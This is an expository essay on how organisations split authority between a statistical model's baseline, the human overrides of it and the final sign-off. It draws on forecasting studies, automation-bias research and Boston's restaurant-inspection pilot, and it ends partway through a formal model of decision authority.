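# Dividing Decision Authority Between a Model, the People Who Depart From It and the Person Who Signs Off

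## Three kinds of authority in one decision

Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies make many routine decisions with the help of a statistical model. Usually somebody can depart from the model's recommendation, and somebody signs off on the final decision. An organisation that calls this "human review" uses one phrase for several powers, and it may struggle to work out which of them failed when a decision goes wrong.

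A consumer loan can involve all three kinds of authority. An applicant asks a bank for €15,000. A model trained on the bank's past loans estimates a 4% chance of default and recommends approval. An analyst reading the file notices that the applicant's employer announced last week that it will close the local plant, and sends the case to the branch manager with a note. The manager reads the note, decides, and signs. If the borrower defaults, or if a refused applicant complains, the manager has to explain the decision.

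The baseline recommendation is the model's advice before anyone departs from it. The analyst's note is a deviation flag, a signal from a person or a system that the baseline may be wrong for this case and needs review. The flag doesn't change the decision by itself. A deviation, or override, happens only if the manager refuses the loan, since approving it would follow the baseline. The signature is the sign-off, by which a named person authorises a decision and agrees to answer for it. It makes the manager the accountable person, who must explain the decision and whom the bank can sanction for it. Another bank might let the analyst refuse loans outright or have a second program raise the flags. In a very small lender, one person may do everything except the scoring.

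The authorities to set the baseline, to depart from it and to sign each need different evidence. The baseline needs to be accurate over many cases. If a model gives borrowers a 4% chance of default, about four in a hundred of them should default, as measured on recent applicants whose records the model was not trained on. A single default is almost no evidence about the model's accuracy. Accuracy is hard to measure even over many cases, because the bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them.

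A deviation needs a different justification. The analyst has to have something the model lacks, usually private information about the case, such as the plant closure. The analyst does not have to be a better forecaster than the model in general. A feeling that the applicant's income looks a bit low is not enough, because the model already accounts for income, based on thousands of outcomes.

Sign-off should depend on whether the signer can understand the recommendation and the objection to it, refuse, and answer for the result, and hardly at all on accuracy. A manager who receives two hundred files at four in the afternoon, with a target to clear them by five, can do none of this, however good the model is and however careful the analyst.

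### The broken leg

The classic reason for departing from a statistical rule comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who in the 1950s compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then somebody learns that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would still rely on the 90% estimate. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the data used to build it contained none.

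The example is persuasive because a broken leg is unusually strong evidence. Anyone can verify it, and its effect on cinema-going is large and obvious. Most of what a reviewer notices in a file is weaker. An analyst may find an applicant evasive on the telephone, and the model has no record of the call, but it is unclear how well evasiveness predicts default. Even the plant closure is a little weaker than a broken leg, since the applicant may already have another job lined up.

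Meehl offered the broken-leg case as a concession while arguing for formulas, which usually did as well as clinicians or better in the comparisons he collected. He also faced a broader objection from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who held that a frequency in a group supports no conclusion about one member. On his view, if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Taken in full, Allport's view makes every case an exception like the broken leg and leaves the baseline with no authority. But somebody must still decide about this person. A reviewer who sets the 80% aside needs another estimate, and over many decisions that estimate will do worse than the frequency unless it draws on information the frequency lacks.

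So the broken-leg example both justifies deviations and limits them. It gives an organisation a reason to ask the reviewer to name the fact behind a deviation, preferably in writing and before the outcome is known, so that someone can later check whether deviations on that ground did better than the baseline would have. The record can also help improve the model. If analysts report plant closures fifty times a year, closures are no longer rare, and the bank can add them to the model, after which analysts can no longer cite them as grounds for overriding it.

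### Gates and switches

A good reason to depart from the baseline can change the outcome only if the person who has it is in a position to act on it. The usual terms for that position are "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop", but people use both loosely. Computer scientists have applied "human-in-the-loop" both to a worker who labels training data and to a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) drop the spatial picture and ask a causal question: what would happen if this person did nothing?

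A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without their contribution. Baum and Laux call this a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent, modify or override them, which Baum and Laux call a switch. The branch manager is a gate as long as no money can leave the bank without a signature. If the bank then lets the system pay out loans under €2,000 immediately, and the manager can only cancel them from a dashboard, the manager becomes a switch for those loans, even if they have the same information as before. Small loans that used to wait while the manager was at lunch are now paid out.

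Baum and Laux address the case in which a supervisor on the loop intervenes. The resulting decision would not have existed without the supervisor, so for that single case they are as necessary as a gatekeeper. The two positions differ only across the whole run of cases, because a gatekeeper is necessary for every decision and a supervisor only for the ones they alter. This difference affects who is responsible for each loan. A gatekeeper signs every loan, but under a supervisor most loans go through only because nobody stopped them, so the bank has to decide in advance whether failing to stop a loan counts as authorising it.

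A person on the loop can exercise control at three times. In the synchronous form, a person watches the system as it runs and can step in at once, like the manager at the dashboard. In the asynchronous form, a person reviews logs or samples every day or week and corrects the system's future behaviour, perhaps by adjusting a threshold or having the model retrained. In the anticipatory form, people set rules before the cases arrive. For example, a credit committee rules that the system may not approve anything above €2,000 by itself, then revises the limit after seeing how it works. Only synchronous control can correct the case at hand. If the system wrongly refuses an applicant on Monday, an audit on Friday doesn't help that applicant, though it may help those who apply the following week.

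Anticipatory control looks a lot like ordinary system design, but Baum and Laux distinguish the two. They call control anticipatory only if the system is already in service, the limits concern a particular setting in which somebody uses it, and that person can revise the limits in light of what the system does. Their example is a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes. The driver cannot control emergency braking in the moment, but may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand. Whether a person is "in the loop" therefore depends on which decision is meant.

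*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, gave engineers ten "levels of automation" for grading how work is divided between people and machines. The levels run from a human doing the whole job to a computer doing the whole job and deciding whether to tell the human. Baum and Laux object that such levels measure how much is automatic but leave out the causal structure. However, the step from level five to level six matches the distinction they draw, because at level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human stops it in time.

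One person can be both gate and overseer. The manager who must sign every loan may also be the person the bank expects to notice when the model starts to go wrong. Baum and Laux consider this possible but uncomfortable, because the manager has a queue to clear as part of the process but is also supposed to stand outside it and doubt it. Signing every file builds familiarity but reduces critical distance. They suggest two remedies for when nobody else is available. An independent person at another level can look at patterns across many decisions or check compliance with the rules, and the system can be designed to reveal disagreements between the operator's judgements and an independent benchmark. They do not think either remedy removes the tension.

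Their scheme also explains why a gate can be worthless as protection. Someone who must approve every case is in the loop by definition, but oversees nothing if they are rubber-stamping, or clicking "approve" without examining the case. A switch that a prepared and attentive person is able to pull may protect people better, and Baum and Laux interpret the European Union's legal duty of human oversight as requiring this. The idea of meaningful human control, discussed mostly in debates about weapons, goes further by requiring that the system respond to relevant human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands both the system and their own responsibility.

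### Watching a system that is usually right

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge offered an explanation for why an attentive, well-meaning person might fail to use a gate or a switch. Engineers, she wrote, install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning at the computer's speed, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check them. Skills also fade without use, so the person who has to take over in an emergency may be badly out of practice.

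Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to spot rare abnormalities. That is the basic case for a deviation flag, but Bainbridge also asked who would notice if the alarm broke. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit may not apply to loan analysts, who read case files rather than watch a display that rarely changes, but the rest of the argument applies fairly well.

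Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should have made people doubt it. It leads them to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems because the system did not flag them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces both findings to research on older automation, in aviation and in monitoring tasks, and finds the bias again among people who work with AI, including in medical diagnosis.

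*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, treats a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of how strongly AI suggestions sway clinicians. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, a smaller drop that still left them wrong more often than right. However, the experimenters made up the suggestions, and most working tools would not be wrong 30% of the time straight after a run of correct answers.

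Other experiments found much lower rates. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect advice from an AI decision aid at a rate of 9.0%, and cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did so at a rate of 3.9%. That experiment measured only one form of the bias, acting on bad advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, though on average they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. Yet 223 dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues tested on skin images relied mainly on their own judgement and little on the AI.

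Averaging these results would be a mistake because the tasks and the people differ too much, and small features of the set-up seem to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. An organisation that requires a written justification for every override but none for agreement adds that kind of effort. There may be good reasons to ask for a justification, as the broken leg suggests, but doing so can discourage people from correcting the model's errors.

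Baum and Laux describe a version of this problem that develops more slowly. They ask whether a person could have formed the same judgement independently, and give the example of a clinician who has used an early-warning system for so long that they have come to see risk in the system's terms. The clinician can still override the system, but relies on a sense of danger that the system helped to shape. The same could happen at the bank, where the analyst is there to notice what the model's risk bands leave out. An analyst who has spent years looking at applicants through those bands may stop noticing it.

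Sometimes working conditions, rather than psychology, keep people from overriding a system. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, collects cases in which people held the power to override only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax records against welfare recipients' reported income, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but many sent them out without proper review, under targets that rewarded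 volume.

An adviser in a Polish job centre might have rightly doubted the algorithm and still changed nothing, and training people to be more sceptical does not help with that. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. To meet these conditions when signing off loans, a manager needs a working "refuse" button, the analyst's note as well as the score, freedom from punishment for refusing, and a bonus that does not depend on how many loans go through. If any of these is missing, the manager can still be blamed for having signed, and the EDPS warns against using overseers as scapegoats in this way.

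### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose the reviewers are conscientious and have real power. We can then calculate whether they improve the decisions. The figures below are invented.

A model makes recommendations in 10,000 cases and is wrong in 500 of them. In the first arrangement, a reviewer looks at every case, corrects 30% of the model's errors and mistakenly overturns 3% of its right answers. The reviewer therefore corrects 150 of the 500 errors but overturns 285 of the 9,500 right answers, so the bank's total rises from 500 errors to 635.

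In the second arrangement, a flag selects 680 cases for review, of which the model got 300 wrong and 380 right. With so few cases, the reviewer has more time for each and now corrects 80% of the errors and wrongly overturns 10% of the right answers. That removes 240 errors and adds 38. The 298 remaining errors are the 60 flagged ones that the reviewer missed, the 38 new ones, and the 200 that were never flagged.

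| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Review of every case | 10,000 | 150 | 285 | 635 |
| Review of flagged cases | 680 | 240 | 38 | 298 |

The general condition is short. Let e be the share of cases in which the baseline is wrong, r the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the error rate is e(1 − r) + w(1 − e). That is lower than e only if

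r·e > w·(1 − e), or equivalently r/w > (1 − e)/e.

When e is 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a reviewer of all cases must be more than 19 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer. The reviewer in the first arrangement has a ratio of only 10. Among the flagged cases, 300 of 680 are errors, so the threshold drops to 380/300, or about 1.27, and the second reviewer's ratio of 8 is well above it. For someone who reviews every case, the required ratio rises as the model improves, reaching 99 at an error rate of 1%.

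Most of this effect comes from the flag. It picks out 60% of the errors and only 4% of the right answers, so an error is 15 times as likely to be flagged as a right answer. This reduces the number of right answers per error from 19 among all cases to 1.27 among flagged ones. Even the mediocre reviewer from the first arrangement would be useful if confined to the 680 flagged cases. Still correcting 30% of the errors and spoiling 3% of the right answers they review, that reviewer would correct 90 errors and spoil about 11 right answers, leaving roughly 421 errors instead of 635.

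Counting errors gives them all equal weight, but an organisation may have good reason to weight them differently. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done twice as much harm as each error the reviewer introduces, the threshold for reviewing everything halves to 9.5, and the first reviewer is just worth having. A bank that fears defaults far more than lost customers could defend a reviewer who raises the total number of mistakes. It should state that preference openly, because the applicants whom the reviewer wrongly turns away are harmed by it.

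The number of overrides is very little help in judging whether a reviewer improves decisions. The first reviewer overrides the baseline in 435 of 10,000 cases, and a perfect reviewer would override it in 500. Their override rates are similar, at 4.35% and 5%, even though the first reviewer makes the decisions worse and the perfect reviewer removes every error. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That may well be automation bias, but flawless officers would also follow the recommendation that often if the system were wrong 5% of the time. Telling the two apart requires checking which overrides and which agreements were right.

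*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) came close to measuring both sides of the inequality directly in a pathology experiment. Medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Here the AI was checking the human, but the gains and losses are counted in the same way. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's answer on whether the proportion was above or below 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those and abandoned a correct answer in 38, so on this count the advice left them slightly worse off. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned a correct answer, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The numbers are small, and this part of the analysis is descriptive only.

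A better reviewer would not correct the 200 errors that nobody flagged, because the reviewer never sees them. Most errors have already been flagged, so the 9,320 unflagged cases contain only those 200 errors and 9,120 right answers, and the required ratio there is 45.6. If the first reviewer checked these cases too, they would correct 60 errors and spoil about 274 right answers. Checking them makes sense only where reviewers almost never overturn a right answer, which is plausible for comparing a payment with a payslip but much less so for judging a borrower's prospects.

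*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checking for payment errors in the main US food-assistance programme, which states and other jurisdictions administer. It assumes by default that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that staff correct 80% of the real errors among the flags, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. The AI cannot detect some kinds of error even if the flagging rate rises to 100%, but ordinary review of the unflagged cases can still find them. If the flagging rate falls to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reach it if they also review unflagged cases in the ordinary way.

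With flagging back at 80% and the staff's correction rate down to 60%, the figures are 17 and 24. The combined approach does slightly worse with poor correction than with missed flags because, in the simulation, an error the AI misses stays in the pool for ordinary review. A flagged case gets no further check after a reviewer has dealt with it, even if the reviewer got it wrong.

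## Sales forecasts and restaurant inspections: scoring departures from the baseline

A company that forecasts next month's sales finds out next month how accurate it was for nearly every product, which makes demand planning a good place to score overrides. A bank, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake. In the usual process, forecasting software extrapolates from past sales to produce a baseline for each product. A planner may then change the number, perhaps because of a promotion that the software has no record of. Managers review the changes in a meeting and approve a plan, which determines what the company will make or buy.

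The usual score for an override is forecast value added, which is the error of the baseline minus the error of the adjusted forecast. Suppose a shop sells 500 jars of honey in May. The software predicted 400, an error of 20%, and a planner who knew about a coming discount raised the forecast to 480, an error of 4%, for a gain of 16 percentage points. In June the shop again sells 500. The software predicted 510, but the planner, still thinking of May, raised the forecast to 560. The error rose from 2% to 12%, a loss of 10 points. The planner's overrides gained an average of 3 points over the two months, but this means little because the gain came entirely from one discount.

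Companies often score more than one person this way. *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024) describes the procedure. The company measures the error of a naive forecast, which may simply repeat last month's sales, and then measures the error again after the software, the planner and each department have produced or changed the forecast. It may find that the planner improved the forecast and the sales department made it worse, or that its expensive software is less accurate than the naive forecast.

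### Which adjustments help

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies based in Britain. The companies were a national retailer, a food company, a pharmaceutical subsidiary and a maker of own-label cleaning products, according to an earlier article on the same research, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007). The researchers also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on review meetings.

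Planners changed 75% of the baselines on average, and 91% at the food company. They changed only about 8% at the retailer, where four people faced more than 26,000 forecasts a week. At the other three companies, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points, a small improvement for a great deal of work.

The effect of an adjustment varied widely with its size and direction. When Fildes and Goodwin sorted the adjustments into quarters by size, the largest tended to improve accuracy most, while the smallest made almost no difference and sometimes made forecasts worse. Lowering a forecast helped much more than raising it. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction because the baseline was already too high. If the three companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of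 3.6.

Fildes and Goodwin think the size of a change matters because senior managers will notice if a large one goes wrong, so planners make large changes only when they have reliable information. Many of the small changes looked to them like a way for planners to show they had been working. They attribute the problem with upward changes to optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing. These motives can't be confirmed from the forecasts, though the pattern is clear.

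The size of an override is also an unreliable sign of good information. Baker (2018), in *Effect of Override Size on Forecast Value Add*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined 703 overrides. Large downward changes again tended to help, but large upward ones made the forecasts worse. Baker attributes the large upward changes to pressure to make the forecast match the company's financial targets. A planner under that pressure may make a large change without any private information about demand.

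Sign-off was weak too. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at such meetings change more of the early forecasts and approve the later ones with little scrutiny once they are tired. This is anecdotal but believable. Reviewers also had little to check an override against, because none of the four companies the researchers observed effectively recorded the reasons for adjustments. In a separate survey of 149 forecasters, mostly American, 69% said their companies did record them.

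A newer analysis is less encouraging about planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of products. A 2023 version of the paper, which Doherty quotes, found that the strongest influences on planners' decisions to step in were the current system forecast, the last error and the last adjustment, all numbers already on their screens. These mattered more than events missing from the data.

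If that is right, many planners who override the software are reacting differently to the same history, without the extra information that justifies an override in the broken-leg case. The researchers had to infer this from patterns in the numbers because none of their data sets recorded why anyone had made a change.

A company can respond without taking the override away. *Forecast value added in demand planning* reports that a statistical correction for bias, applied after the planners had made their adjustments, improved the results. This correction in effect keeps the planners' information while discounting their habitual optimism. Baker proposed reversing the usual deviation flag, so that software warns when a person's override is unlikely to help. The warning is based on how accurate the baseline has been, how large the change is relative to ordinary fluctuations in sales, and whether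 the change goes up or down. At a sporting goods retailer, the software classified overrides correctly about 80% of the time. That figure is impressive only if useful and useless overrides are both reasonably common. If 80% of overrides were useless, a program that called every override useless would also be right 80% of the time.

### What overrides earn

Retailers want accurate forecasts because they help profit, and two experiments with car parts measured how overrides affected profit. The first, reported in Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), took place at an American retailer with a tool that picked out poorly selling products for removal from particular stores. The retailer's buyers, whom the study calls merchants, could veto a removal, and they vetoed more than half, according to George Mason University's *In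 an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The retailer wanted to know whether the vetoes reflected useful knowledge or only pride.

Over 12 months, the retailer applied the vetoes on more than 30,000 products in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The vetoes reduced profitability by 5.77%. But they raised it by more than 23% for products in their growth stage, which had recently come on the market. The overall result was negative because the great majority of products were mature or in decline, and the tool did better on those.

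The explanation is private information. A new part has almost no sales history for a tool to learn from, but its supplier already knows whether it is failing. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through the dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer, so the supplier sees failures well before an independent retailer sells any of those parts. Buyers told the researchers in interviews that they talk to suppliers all the time. Suppliers can add little about a part such as a brake pad that already has ten years of sales history.

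The merchants did better in a follow-up experiment at a spare-parts chain, which Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. Merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to work out the stock. This raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. The contrast between the two experiments suggests that people should correct a model's inputs and leave its outputs alone, but it does not establish this, because the experiments also differ in other ways, including the decision at stake.

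In the follow-up's appendix, which covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, Kesavan and colleagues set out when an adjustment removes more error than it adds. Call the algorithm's error ε, positive when the forecast is too high, and the merchant's adjustment η. After the adjustment, the variance of the error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

Every adjustment adds some variance of its own, the middle term, and random adjustments add only that. Adjustments reduce the total variance only if they offset the algorithm's errors, lowering forecasts that are too high and raising those that are too low, strongly enough that cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). This is the condition under which review helps, restated for quantities instead of right and wrong answers. A merchant can have real information and still fail to meet it. The merchants in this experiment met it. Their adjustments added 2,361 units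 of variance, but the covariance was −2,065 and counts twice, so the total fell by about 1,768.

The gains were again concentrated in certain products. When merchants could intervene, the mean squared error fell from 5.98 to 2.35 for growth products, but only from 2.26 to 2.25 for established ones. About 97% of the net gain in profit came from the 20% of products with the highest gross margin. The merchants' changes lost money on products between the 20th and 40th percentiles of gross margin.

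### When the errors differ in cost

Doherty, who works for a company that sells supply-chain software, objects that forecast value added rewards accuracy rather than profit. An override can make a forecast more accurate without earning a business anything, and a less accurate forecast may be more profitable if running out of stock costs far more than having too much. The follow-up experiment supports the general point, since Kesavan and colleagues found that better forecasts need not bring higher profits.

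Fildes and Goodwin had found the problem at the retailer they studied, where upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. Instead of predicting likely sales, the planners were often estimating a level that demand would rarely exceed, so that the shelves would not run empty. Their numbers were very inaccurate when scored as forecasts, but nobody had told them, or the managers who used the numbers, whether "forecast" meant likely sales or this higher level.

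They propose separating the forecast from the stocking decision. The forecast estimates the most likely demand and is scored for accuracy, and the stocking decision then allows for costs. If a lost sale costs €9 and an unsold item costs €1, the shop should stock up to the level that demand exceeds only one time in ten. Once the costs are stated, a formula can find that level from the spread of past demand, so planners don't need to add a safety margin to the forecast. The retailer had never decided what risk of running out it would accept, or checked whether its adjustments led to overstocking.

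This answer works where the company can name its costs, but sometimes only the person overriding the system has noticed them. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, found that store managers improved on automatic orders by considering the staff time needed to handle deliveries and the extra sales from fuller shelves, both of which the system ignored. The managers moved orders from busy days to quiet ones. The researchers then built a method that learned from these changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. Scoring the managers on forecast accuracy would not have measured what they were doing well.

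Profit is a better measure than forecast value added, but it is harder to use. Anyone can calculate forecast value added afterwards, because the software's forecast and the actual sales are both on record. There is no record of what a store would have earned had it ignored the buyer, so the car-parts studies needed experiments.

Doherty also objects that the score cannot separate insight from luck. The planner raised the honey forecast because of a discount, but sales might have risen because of a cold spell. This is true for a single month, but over hundreds of forecasts luck should roughly cancel out, and a planner who keeps beating the baseline probably knows something, even if the score doesn't show what. Doherty thinks it would be misguided to ask planners to justify their overrides, since nobody could prove that the stated reason caused the result. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording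 the reason for every adjustment. Their position is stronger, because a company can see which kinds of reason tend to accompany successful adjustments without proving the cause of any one result.

### Boston's mixed lists

Restaurant inspections are harder to score because inspectors find violations only in the kitchens they visit. In 2016, Boston's Inspectional Services Department ran a pilot that avoided part of this problem. The department had 20 to 30 inspectors, each covering one or more of 22 wards for two years at a time. They did not have time to visit every restaurant at least twice a year, as the department wanted. They chose where to go, with the main instruction to prioritize the restaurants that posed the greatest risk to public health.

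*How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes how the head inspector asked inspectors to rank the restaurants in their ward before each of four two-week periods. A simple algorithm ranked the same restaurants by their average number of past violations. A more elaborate algorithm also used data from the review site Yelp. It was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The city then shuffled together the top 15 restaurants from each of the three rankings to make a docket, or list of visits, for each inspector. Inspectors were to work down the list in order.

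Because the inspectors had ranked their restaurants first, the researchers knew where the inspectors would have gone without help. The outcome was a weighted count of violations, with 1 point for a minor defect such as standing water, 2 for a critical violation such as fruit flies, and 5 for a risk factor for food-borne illness such as poor refrigeration.

| Ranking | Weighted violations per visit | Share of listed restaurants visited |
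|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' own | 8.19 | 61% |
| Past violations only | 12.21 | 32% |
| Past violations and Yelp data | 12.70 | 31% |

Either algorithm led inspectors to restaurants with about 50% more weighted violations than the inspectors' own rankings did, but inspectors were half as likely to visit the restaurants an algorithm had ranked highly. The Yelp data seemed to add very little. A later draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), treats restaurants that appeared on several lists separately, and its figures differ somewhat. It reports 6.8 violations for restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly, and about 5 more for those that only one of the algorithms had. According to the draft, the pilot was too small to rule out a sizeable difference between the two algorithms.

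The comparison could mislead because inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the dockets. If they used their experience to pick the dirtiest restaurants from the algorithms' lists and skip the clean ones, the visited restaurants would make the algorithms look better than they were, and the skipping would have been good judgement. Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors had favoured restaurants near the top of the algorithms' rankings and, in the later draft, found no sign of it. But this test can't detect selection based on inspectors' private information, because the rankings don't reflect it.

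Suppose the restaurants that inspectors skipped on their own lists were as dirty as the ones they visited. The Yelp-based list would then be no better than theirs only if the 69% of it that they skipped averaged about 6 weighted violations, half the figure for the part they visited. Inspectors may have been that skilled at choosing from the Yelp-based list, but it would be odd if they had put restaurants averaging 8.19 weighted violations on their own.

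### Why the inspectors went elsewhere

When asked afterwards, inspectors most often said that the lists ignored distance. They had tried to go to nearby restaurants that they thought likely to have violations. This was a legitimate reason, since the department encouraged short trips as a secondary aim. But Glaeser and colleagues compared the distance of each inspector's next trip with the distance to the nearest unvisited restaurant that an algorithm had put on the docket, and the algorithm's restaurant was often closer.

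The researchers tested other aims in the same way. The restaurants that inspectors ranked highly had gone 181 days since their last inspection, against 165 and 153 days for the algorithms' choices, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The inspectors' choices had slightly fewer violations at every level of severity, so they were not accepting fewer violations in order to find more serious ones. Inspectors also did not favour more popular restaurants, where a lapse would affect more customers. The final article, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* by Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), is slightly more favourable to the inspectors, concluding that they overrode the lists partly to pursue other objectives, but without improving the outcome.

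Fairness is harder to dismiss because nobody tested it. In the 2019 data, restaurants with ethnic cuisine made up 54% of those that each algorithm ranked highly and 32% of the inspectors' choices. A record of past violations may also reflect how strict the previous inspector was. A city could reasonably decide that such records don't justify sending inspectors disproportionately to immigrants' restaurants. There is no evidence that Boston's inspectors left restaurants out for this reason, but if they did, a count of violations would score those decisions as mistakes.

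Glaeser and colleagues cautiously favour strong prior beliefs as the explanation. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, older businesses and cheaper ones. The inspectors' choices leaned that way. In the 2022 draft, restaurants that only the inspectors ranked highly were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for those that only one or the other algorithm ranked highly. Most of the other differences were small. If the inspectors were relying on such rules of thumb, they were using a worse model of their own rather than private information about the particular restaurant.

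Algorithm aversion, people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake even when it is more accurate than they are, is another possible explanation but an unlikely one. To prevent it, the department did not mention an algorithm to inspectors. It presented the dockets as a new way of doing inspections and said that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations. Inspectors reportedly liked the idea. They may simply have preferred their own opinion to anybody else's advice, which would have produced the same behaviour and which hiding the algorithm would not prevent.

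Boston experimented with targeted inspections for a few more years, then returned to its old system. Its inspectors had overridden good advice, as other officials do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* finds that most judges who overrule a bail algorithm do worse than it would have. But the pilot does not show that an algorithm should generally choose whom to inspect. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in Senegal, where tax inspectors selected half of the year's audits and a risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. As in Boston, staff ignored the algorithm, and the audits it selected were 18 percentage points less likely to take place. Those audits also detected 89% less evasion, so the Senegalese inspectors were right to ignore it. The researchers point to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the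 task and the limits of the data, and estimate that even a machine-learning model would have done only moderately better than the simple score.

An organisation therefore has to run the comparison before it decides who should prevail, and few inspection departments seem to have done so. Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 departments, and all of them gave inspectors considerable authority over where to go. In the earlier round of 29 departments, over 70% rated the importance of inspectors' discretion at 4 or 5 out of 5. Managers gave sensible reasons. One said that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches because they get busy and fall behind on hygiene, although a department could also add the fixture list to the model. Two departments valued discretion because it protects inspectors from burnout, which a count of violations would not measure.

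When departments offered algorithmic recommendations, many inspectors did not use them. In one department, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used them, and only four used them every week.

### Why an organisation might let the less accurate party decide

Despite this evidence, it may make sense to leave the final decision with a buyer or an inspector whose overrides do harm on average. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) argue in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that people have less reason to gather information when they cannot make the decision.

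In this model, an organisation must choose one of several projects without knowing at first what each is worth. The best one is worth B to the organisation. The employee prefers a different project, which is worth αB to the organisation, where α is at most 1 and measures how well the employee's choice serves the organisation. Some projects are so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing blindly. With probability e, the employee discovers what the projects are worth, and a higher e takes more effort. The AI discovers this with probability E and always picks the best project for the organisation. Whichever of them lacks authority can still report what it has found, and the other will use the report if it has found nothing itself.

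If the employee decides, the organisation can expect

eαB + (1 − e)EB,

and if the AI decides,

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

For any given effort, the second is larger than the first by eE(1 − α)B, because the AI picks the better project when both have found the answer. So if effort never changed, the AI should always decide.

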